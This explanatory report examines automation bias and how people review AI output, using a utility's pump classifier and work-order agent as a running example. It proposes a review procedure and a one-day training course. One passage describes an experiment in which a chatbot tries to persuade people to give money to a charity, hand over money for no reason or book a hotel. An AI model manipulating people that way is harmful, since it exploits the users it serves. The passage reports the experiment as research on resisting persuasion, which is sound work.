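The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. A planner who believed that 0.5% of drafts were wrong, when 5% were, would see no reason to check and would let all the errors through. Lijo tested this kind of mistake on an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. With the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

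That experiment says nothing direct about people, but telling the planner the measured error rate for each type of pump would cost little.

The model also includes every loss, no matter who bears it. But a planner who is judged only on minutes spent per order, and never hears about wasted visits, has a reason to check less than the utility would want.

### Judging the pump before seeing the label

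A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think through a decision before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, citing examples such as checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did, but people tended to like the more effective designs less. It was most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. A planner who finds the extra step tedious may click through it, so the utility should reserve it for decisions where an error would have serious consequences.

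One way to make reviewers think for themselves is to have them make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Orson Xu and colleagues tested this order in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI tool, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Even physicians did so, although their accuracy otherwise held steady when the AI was wrong, and their deference was particularly strong when they saw an AI-written explanation first. The news item doesn't give the size of the effect.

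The pump example shows why the order matters. Suppose again that the planner is right about 90% of pumps and the classifier about 95%, with independent errors. If the planner judges all 200 pumps before seeing the labels, the two will disagree on 28 pumps and both be wrong on one. If a technician then settles every disagreement correctly, only that one pump will have the wrong label, compared with ten if the planner always follows the classifier.

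Now suppose the planner sees the labels first and therefore drops half of the objections they would otherwise have made. Alone, the planner would have been right about nine of the pumps the classifier mislabeled, so four or five of those errors now go unchallenged. With the pump that both got wrong, that makes five or six wrong labels.

People who have already committed to an answer may also ignore good advice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Some had no reason to change because they already agreed with the AI, but the figures suggest that right advice changed their minds no more often than wrong advice. The utility can avoid this problem by collecting more evidence after a disagreement, instead of asking the planner to reconsider.

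Hiding the label from the planner is hard because the agent drafts a work order only when the classifier shows a red light, so receiving a draft reveals the label. The planner can judge a pump independently only if its vibration trace arrives before the draft, mixed in with traces from pumps with green lights.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An AI system's explanations may not help a reviewer catch its errors, although suppliers often offer them for that purpose. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations could make a system more acceptable to its users but often failed to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. The review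 excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it left out some relevant experiments.

In the skin-diagnosis experiment, explanations written by an LLM improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as further evidence.

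Explanations may work better when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos et al. (2023), whom Lijo cites, showed in experiments that people weigh the cost of checking against the stakes. Two explanations for the same red light could therefore have very different effects:

- "The vibration pattern is consistent with early bearing wear."
- "Vibration has risen from 2.8 to 7.1 mm/s since 3 March, at the same speed and load. The trace is attached."

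The first sounds expert but gives the planner nothing to check. The planner can compare the second with the trace in a few seconds, and might notice that the load did change on 3 March. Romeo and Conti similarly recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer independently.

If an LLM writes the explanation, its figures could be wrong too. The display should therefore take the readings directly from the sensor database and not from the LLM's text.

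### Evidence from another instrument

A second instrument can catch errors that the planner couldn't find by studying the same trace longer. In 50 weeks, the classifier produces 670 red lights, of which 180 are real faults. Suppose a technician tests each of these pumps with a handheld meter that detects 90% of faults and clears 95% of healthy pumps. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, the meter flags 162 of the faulty pumps and about 25 of the healthy ones. The crew then strips down about 187 pumps instead of 670, and 87% of them are faulty.

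The meter also reads normal on 18 pumps that do have a fault. A pump with a red light and a normal meter reading has about a 4% chance of a fault, twice the average for all pumps, so the technician should test it again soon.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose half the false alarms come from pipework that resonates at certain speeds. A vibration meter held against the pump would pick up the resonance too and confirm all 245 of those alarms. Only 39% of the confirmed pumps would then be faulty, instead of 87%. Bearing temperature or an oil sample would be a better second check, because resonance affects neither directly.

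Another AI system can provide a partly independent check on text such as a work order. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up if the utility used several systems. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

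### Deciding in advance what a right answer contains

Omissions are difficult to catch because nothing on the page draws attention to them. A work order can read well even if it leaves out the step of isolating the pump from its power supply. Omissions aren't always harder to catch than other errors, though. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught about the same share of each, but no more than about a third of either.

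*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a way to help AI systems notice omissions when comparing clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The researchers measured how often a system could tell a note with an omission from the complete version, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. A system that gave each note an overall score was right 57% of the time. A system that first listed the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then marked each fact as present or absent in the note was right 79% of the time.

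The list alone accounted for only about a third of this gain. When the researchers gave the first system a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it reached 63%, or 70% if it could also reason at length before answering. Most of the gain came from requiring a separate answer for each fact. Even so, a version that flagged notes with missing critical facts caught only about a fifth of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of complete notes. The experiment tested AI reviewers, but a planner could use the same design, which resembles the checklists that pilots and surgeons use.

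Writing down the requirements before using an AI can also change how people judge its work. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 72 developers who had all taken courses in defining software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a short program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether a set of requests could share limited resources. The researchers divided the developers into three groups of 24:

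- One group started coding without writing a specification.
- Another filled in a light template with the program's goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and criteria for acceptance.
- The third filled in a full template, which also asked for conditions that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases and rules for breaking ties.

The developers wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their program passed them. They then estimated how well it would do on the researchers' 33 hidden tests.

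| Specification | Average hidden tests failed | Share passed | Error in developers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 35% | 22.8 points too high |
| Light | 19.7 | 40% | 5.7 points too high |
| Full | 11.4 | 66% | 22.2 points too low |

The full specification cut failures by 47%, while the light one cut them by only 9%. The biggest change was on tests of conditions that must always hold. Programs written without a specification failed 93% of these tests, compared with 31% for those written with a full one. Even with a full specification, only one of the 24 programs passed every test.

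The difference in failures between the groups was large and statistically significant in a direct comparison. In a more detailed model, the benefit of the full specification was about the same size but no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The developers' experience and the number of prompts they wrote did not explain the difference.

Developers with a full specification underestimated their results by about as much as developers without one overestimated theirs. Those without a specification expected to pass about 57% of the tests and passed 35%, while those with a full one expected to pass about 43% and passed 66%. Writing out everything that could go wrong seems to have made developers warier of the code in general. The experiment doesn't show that they became better at telling which parts were wrong.

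The light specification produced the most accurate estimates at first, but this didn't last. The researchers then added a requirement, such as a ban on meetings starting after 3 p.m. on a Friday, and asked the developers to revise their programs. Afterwards, the group with the light specification underestimated its results by 17 points and the group with the full one by 18. Developers without a specification still overestimated theirs by 23.

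The hidden tests make the overconfidence look somewhat worse than it was, because they covered plausible rules that the task description did not mention. Some developers may have judged their program correctly by their own understanding of the task. The same problem can occur in real work, where a planner and an agent can disagree about what a work order should contain if nobody has written it down.

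ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, so its failure counts don't indicate how often current models fail. Underconfidence could waste more time with a better model, because developers would rework more sound code. The full template is still the utility's best guide to what belongs on a checklist, particularly the conditions that must always hold and the things an order must never do. The experiment gives no reason to expect that the checklist will also make the planner's confidence accurate.

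### What reviewers accept as evidence

Software teams already have a formal check like the planner's. A developer, or now often an AI agent, submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it enters the shared code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them they have checked a change enough to approve it.

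| Answer | Code by a person | Code by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author or the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

When reviewers couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% also said they would typically block approval of a change by an AI, compared with 19.4% for a change by a person. Among those who found AI code harder to approve, the most common reason was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as unwritten rules or earlier decisions. Some also distrusted tests the AI had written, which are a weak check because they may share the code's mistakes.

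In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI code than human code even when both had passed automated tests. The gap was widest for changes that tidy up code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The true gap is probably smaller, because the survey always asked about human code first and worded the two questions differently.

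These are reviewers' own accounts of what they do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which the researchers had labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in the same way, which suggests they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, telling 385 developers that code came from an AI had no clear effect on which changes they accepted. They did accept more wrong changes when the code was complex.

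Reviews also look less strict in real records than in the survey answers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with it, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell meanwhile. Nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty, so some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. But the pattern fits the usual decline in checking when a system seems reliable.

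People who write code outside software teams often have no formal check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts in which researchers described a task they had done with AI. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher judged the code by running it, and in 19.4% by reading it. Researchers mentioned automated tests in only 2.8% of the accounts and a review by a colleague in 2.0%. Code that runs without an error message can still give a wrong answer.

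The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably linked to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves. A manager at the utility therefore learns little by asking planners whether they feel they have checked an order properly, and would learn more from a record of which readings they looked at.

### Reviewing one work order

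The procedure below applies these findings to a red light on pump 117, one of about 13 red lights in a typical week. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and software, and nobody has tested the steps together, so the utility should expect to adjust them.

1. At the start of the week, the planner receives 26 vibration traces without labels, 13 from the pumps with red lights and 13 from randomly chosen pumps with green ones. The planner marks each pump as faulty, healthy or unsure. Pump 117 looks healthy, because its vibration rose on the day its load did.
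2. The screen then shows the classifier's labels. When the planner and the classifier both consider a pump faulty, the planner goes on to the draft work order. Pump 117 has a red light, so a technician measures its bearing temperature and takes an oil sample. Any green-light pump that the planner marked as faulty gets the same treatment, as does any pump the planner was unsure about.
3. If these readings show a fault, the planner opens the draft and compares it with a list that the utility wrote in advance, answering yes or no to each question. Does the order name the right pump? Does it cite a reading that shows the fault? Does it isolate the power supply? Do the parts match the model now installed? Is the date early enough? Will the standby pump be running during the work?
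4. If any answer is no, the planner corrects the draft or returns it. The approved order carries the planner's name, so the crew knows whom to ask.
5. The crew records what it finds inside the pump, and the planner sees the result.

Ordinary software can handle part of the third step. It can block any order that has no isolation step or would stop two pumps at the same station, leaving the planner to judge the evidence and the date.

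The planner's part takes at most 78 minutes a week at one minute per trace and four minutes per draft, compared with 26 minutes at two minutes per order. Pump 117's temperature and oil are both normal, so the planner cancels the order and asks the technician to test the pump again the following week.

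## Training engineers to rely on AI appropriately

The review of pump 117 works only if the planner can read a vibration trace and is willing to disagree with a red light. A course can teach people to read traces, but it is less clear whether it can keep them checking a system that is nearly always right. The results depend a good deal on whether the course tells people about failures or lets them experience some themselves.

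### Physicians with 20 hours of training

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

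According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. The main score therefore covers their reasoning as well as their final answer. The assessors did not know which group a physician was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
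|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did no harm on those three, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points on average on the cases with planted errors.

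The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it. It can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the training prevented nearly half of the harm, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, researchers would need four groups, trained and untrained, each with and without the planted errors.

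*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial that also had no untrained group. Among the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those who could use an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The abstract presents this as a sign of the "critical need for AI education", but the trial measured the effect of LLM access, not of training. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they left good advice unused despite their training.

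The second trial offers a baseline for judging the first. Trained physicians whose LLM advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, while trained physicians with no LLM scored 42.6%. The comparison is rough because the cases and participants may have differed, but it fits Skitka's finding that an aid can mislead people on some events and still do more good than harm.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who reads a wrong entry in a textbook may also make a wrong diagnosis, and that would not be automation bias. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human source. An experiment in Sánchez's review also supports their objection, since wrong advice did about as much harm when it was labeled as human as when it was labeled as AI.

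A wrong work order costs the utility £400 whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the objection makes little difference to the case for checking, but it matters more for deciding what to teach. If people tend to accept wrong statements from any source that is usually right, an hour spent checking recommendations against the pump itself is probably worth more than an hour on how LLMs work. It would also prepare the crew for a contractor's mistaken report.

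### Warnings compared with experienced failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology separated these two kinds of training in a series of experiments. In a simulation, engineering students supervised a spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They could check everything the aid reported by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The aid was not a learned system, but in other ways the experiments were close to the pump crew's work.

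In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) gave 24 students a four-hour session on finding and managing faults by hand, then taught them to use a diagnostic aid on a second day. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about these failures.

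Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and stayed silent on the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures during practice. The groups were small (roughly eight of ten people missed it in one and two of eleven in the other), but a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

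When the aid stayed silent again three faults later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group missed the fault. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. A utility could wait for its engineers to learn the same way on the job, but it would lose a pump in the process.

The training did not help when the aid made a different kind of error. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms made students call up more readings while the aid reported nothing wrong (about 19 a minute instead of 14), but it did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly.

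Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier tried the reverse, giving participants wrong diagnoses during practice. They reported that these participants later checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only heard a warning, but did not call up any more readings while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function failed, which is sensible and close to what Lee and See call specific trust. A course therefore has to include each kind of failure that it is meant to teach people to catch.

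In 50 weeks, the pump crew's classifier produces about 490 false red lights and 20 false green ones. The crew gets plenty of practice with false alarms but almost none with missed faults, most of which nobody discovers until the pump fails. If the Berlin results carry over, learning to doubt red lights will not make the crew any quicker to doubt green ones.

A larger experiment confirmed that seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students, all of whom had passed a test of finding faults by hand and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it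 fail (20.4%).

The researchers also tracked trust and checking over time in the groups that worked longest with the aid. After the early failure, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the failure continued to look at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. A trust survey at the end of the session would have suggested that the lesson had mostly worn off, even though these students were still checking more.

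Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up all the readings they needed to see that it was false. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three, for example, said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. A rule that the planner must open the trace before approving an order would not catch this error. Asking the planner to write down the reading might, although the experiment did not test that.

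These are good results by the standards of the field, but the sessions lasted two hours at most. The pump crew would have to keep checking for months between failures, and nobody measured whether people do. The error rates also varied widely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the two earlier experiments, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to the utility than its size.

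Exposure to failures can also backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI system classified each review and highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. Some participants first did a debugging exercise with eight reviews, in which they corrected the highlights, judged whether the AI was right, and got feedback each time. Afterwards, these participants relied on the AI less but no more appropriately, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

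This exercise probably did worse than the Berlin practice for two reasons. First, the AI's advice was wrong on half of the eight reviews, which could easily give people too low an opinion of it. He and colleagues found that people who saw its weaknesses early underestimated its performance. Second, the participants had no dependable way to check a review. The Berlin students had gauges and had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, so they could respond to a failure by checking more. People who can't check can only trust the system less, and will then reject good advice along with bad.

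*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey's review with Parasuraman, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the experiments, in which experiencing failures greatly reduced the bias but left a few errors, and instructions alone worked much less well.

### Lessons about how AI works

Most AI courses explain the technology, partly because explanation is inexpensive and can be given to any number of people. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, a longer explanation of the mechanism was followed by more errors. Short lessons have had better results in other trials, but only under some conditions. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) found that some forms of tutorial helped some people rely on a model more appropriately.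 This result is not enough to justify teaching everyone machine learning.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a more unusual lesson called LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then pick the response that a reward system rates best. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

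People who played the game rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did (55.2 against 51.4 on a ten-question scale). Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7, but trust also fell in the control group, from 4.91 to 4.54, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Without a control group, the researchers might well have attributed the whole drop to the game.

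The game did seem to change behaviour. Its players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, so if half of a group would normally give in, about 37% would do so after playing. This estimate is not very precise, as the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. It is also unclear whether players became better judges of what to accept, because they were less likely to be persuaded by the charity as well as by the swindle.

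Fan and colleagues found that neither higher literacy nor lower trust explained the effect. People with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade. The effect may have come from the game's examples of manipulation, emotional appeals and personalised persuasion, which showed players the tricks that the chatbot later used. The game would then be partly a lesson about failures, like the Berlin practice, but the experiment didn't test these examples separately from the rest of the game. The participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

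Many companies judge an AI course by a literacy quiz or a survey of attitudes at the end. In this experiment, literacy scores rose and behaviour changed, but the rise in scores did not predict the change in behaviour, so an engineering manager could not have used a quiz to identify the people who were still easy to persuade.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a class in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practiced using it. They ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that the AI had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped. All the students received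 the lecture, so the study can't show whether it reduced the number who got worse.

Support given while someone is making a decision may help in some ways that a course can't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the screen also showed accuracy cues for each case.

### Doctrine and certification in two air-defence systems

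Trained engineers still work within the default modes, staffing and time limits that their organisation sets. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the effect of these choices by comparing two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them, and can fire with or without a human decision. Because their modes are similar, the comparison is mostly about how the two services use them.

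The Army's written guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defence system, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics described the training as rote drill with little practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the Gulf War a decade earlier. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people on allied aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. The operator had the authority to refuse the attack but had little preparation for making that decision.

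The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, even when AEGIS could do it automatically. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy may malfunction, and tells them to send aircraft for a closer look if there is time. The earlier experiments support teaching people about specific failures like this one, and the manual also gives sailors a way to check.

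But the Navy's approach did not prevent a disaster either. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. They relied on the system too little, or at least failed to take in what it was showing, and far more people died than in the Patriot errors.

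The comparison covers only two services and a handful of accidents, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Patriot's crews also faced ballistic missiles, which could justify a faster default. The comparison is still useful to the utility because the Army's operators received several messages at once, most of them from outside the classroom. If the work-order screen approves every draft after two minutes unless the planner objects, a day of training on the value of objecting will have little effect, so the utility should fix the default first.

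Certification also determines who may do the job and when that permission expires. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for what users understand, and they contrast aviation with cars. Pilots typically keep to one type of aircraft, since training for another is expensive. Tesla drivers can receive new driver-assistance features in an overnight software update, with no test and only notes that they are free to ignore. Even in aviation, Boeing did not properly inform pilots about a new flight-control program on the 737 Max, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. A certificate for "AI" in general would have the same weakness as Tesla's notes. The utility's certificate should name the classifier and its version, and a major update should suspend it until the holder has practised with the new version.

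### What laws and professional bodies require

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. It allowed for differences in people's experience and in the setting. It didn't specify a syllabus or test, so a company could meet the requirement with either a good simulator or a poor slide deck.

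Article 14 addresses overtrust more directly. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Another article requires the user's organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, so a utility in the EU would need to determine whether its pump classifier is one.

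In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would replace companies' literacy duty with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy, and would postpone the high-risk rules beyond August 2026. An engineer planning a course should work from the current consolidated law, not a training company's summary of the 2024 text. Whichever version applies, being aware of automation bias is a weak standard, since the Berlin students who missed the silent fault had heard a warning about it the same day.

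CISA and ASD's ACSC give more practical advice, which is to train people to check AI output against other sources and keep up their manual skills. This gives people a way to check the output, which participants in the hotel-review experiment lacked. But the advice covers only what to teach, and leaves each owner to design the exercises and decide whether they have worked.

Older professions have more experience of practising failures, mostly with conventional automation.

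| Field | What people must learn or do | Practice with failures | What the profession checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying (US) | Hand-fly in unusual conditions, including after losing reliable airspeed readings | Yes, in a simulator | Handling of the aircraft |
| Nuclear control rooms (US) | Requalify as an operator at least every two years | Yes, including faulty instruments and automatic controls | Written examination and a yearly operating test |
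| Power grid control (North America) | Hold an operator's certificate and train for emergencies | Yes, on simulators for operators of the most critical facilities | Certification examination |
| Structural and other professional engineering (US) | Sign only work within one's competence and prepared under one's direction | None required by this rule | Conduct, usually after a complaint |
| Software testing (the ISTQB's AI testing certificate) | Learn how to test AI systems, including what automation bias is | Some exercises with models, but automation bias is a topic to explain | Multiple-choice examination |

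The airspeed exercise gives pilots practice with a failure much like the one that began a real accident. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. Kahn and colleagues recount that the pilots then stalled the aircraft, which its automation normally prevented, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

None of the requirements in the table measures whether people afterwards accept fewer wrong outputs from a learned system. The simulator tests come closest, because the examiner can see whether an operator notices a faulty instrument. The structural engineer's rule creates a strong duty to check an AI's calculation before signing it, but it provides no practice in finding mistakes. Water utilities could run a smaller version of the nuclear operating test with old sensor data and an ordinary laptop.

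### A one-day course for the pump team

The course below is for the planner, the technicians and the integrator together. It doesn't include a lecture on neural networks, although the integrator may need one separately to design better tests.

| Time | Activity | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Work out what the lights mean: 27% of red lights are real faults, and one green light in about 470 hides one | **Lacking.** The arithmetic is sound, but no trial here tested teaching it to engineers |
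| 9:45 | Learn which pumps the classifier gets wrong, such as those with variable-speed drives | **Moderate.** People used such knowledge well in short online experiments |
| 10:45 | Diagnose pumps from traces and meter readings, with the classifier's labels hidden | **Indirect.** The students in Berlin learned this first, but nobody tested the course without it |
| 13:00 | Replay old sensor data with the labels showing, including missed faults and false alarms | **The best available.** Bahner and colleagues and Reichenbach and colleagues found fewer errors after experienced failures, in small or short experiments |
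| 14:15 | Go through every mistake and give the true error rates | **Lacking.** Hayden and colleagues recommend a debriefing but did not test one separately |
| 15:00 | Review draft work orders, some with a missing step or the wrong pump | **Lacking for LLM drafts.** The Berlin aid gave alarms and diagnoses, not written orders |
| 15:45 | Switch the agent off and run one station by hand | **Lacking.** Official guidance and other industries' practice support it, but no trial here measured its effect on reliance |
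| 16:15 | Take an individual practical test | **Lacking.** Other professions certify people this way, without measuring its effect on reliance |

The replay after lunch is the most important part and needs the most preparation. At the classifier's real error rate, a trainee would have to look at about 500 weekly labels to see one missed fault, so the replay has to contain far more errors than normal work does. A set of 60 records could include five missed faults and ten false alarms. The missed faults can come from the monthly rounds with the handheld meter, which should reveal about five a year. Real cases are better than invented ones because the trace will contain whatever caused the classifier's error.

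Trainees should not know which records are wrong, or they will practise looking for known errors instead of deciding when to check. They should be able to call up the trace, the bearing temperature and the load for each pump, just as at work. For each decision, they should write down the reading they based it on. Writing it down might have helped the students who looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in, but this is a guess.

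After an hour of replay in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, the technicians may reasonably conclude that the classifier is poor, as the hotel-review participants seem to have done. In the debriefing, the instructor should correct this impression by showing them that in normal work about one label in 20 is wrong, and that nearly all of those errors are false alarms. The technicians should leave with a list of pumps where an extra check is worthwhile, and with permission to accept most of the other green lights.

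The work-order session needs its own errors because practice with sensor labels may not carry over to text. At least one draft should omit the step that isolates the pump's power supply, and another should be entirely correct. Trainees use the checklist that the utility wrote in advance and answer each question separately. The integrator should take part as a trainee here too, not just as the person who knows the answers, because an integrator who misses two of the errors may reconsider giving the next planner two minutes per order.

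People who pass the practical test may approve the agent's work orders. Those who fail can retake it with different records after more practice. The certificate should last a year. That period comes from the nuclear operating test and isn't based on evidence about how quickly people forget. Because the Berlin experiments ended within hours, they can't show whether the effects of training last for months. The utility might therefore add a 20-minute replay every three months, or occasionally insert a known error into normal work and see who catches it.

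## Measuring whether reliance has improved

A planner who passes the practical test at the end of the course might have passed it before taking the course. To measure the effect of training, the utility has to give people AI outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong, then compare what they do before and after the course, or compare people who took it with people who didn't. Asking people whether they have improved is quicker, but people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

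### What people report about themselves

METR's trial of 16 software developers is the best-known example. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid the developers to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

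| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The experts had a reason to be careful, because the researchers offered $50 for a perfect forecast and less as the squared error grew. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so even its lower end is far from the time saving the developers believed they had made.

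The trial measured speed, not how many wrong suggestions the developers accepted. But people who misjudge how long they have just worked are unlikely to estimate their errors more accurately, since they can't remember errors they never noticed.

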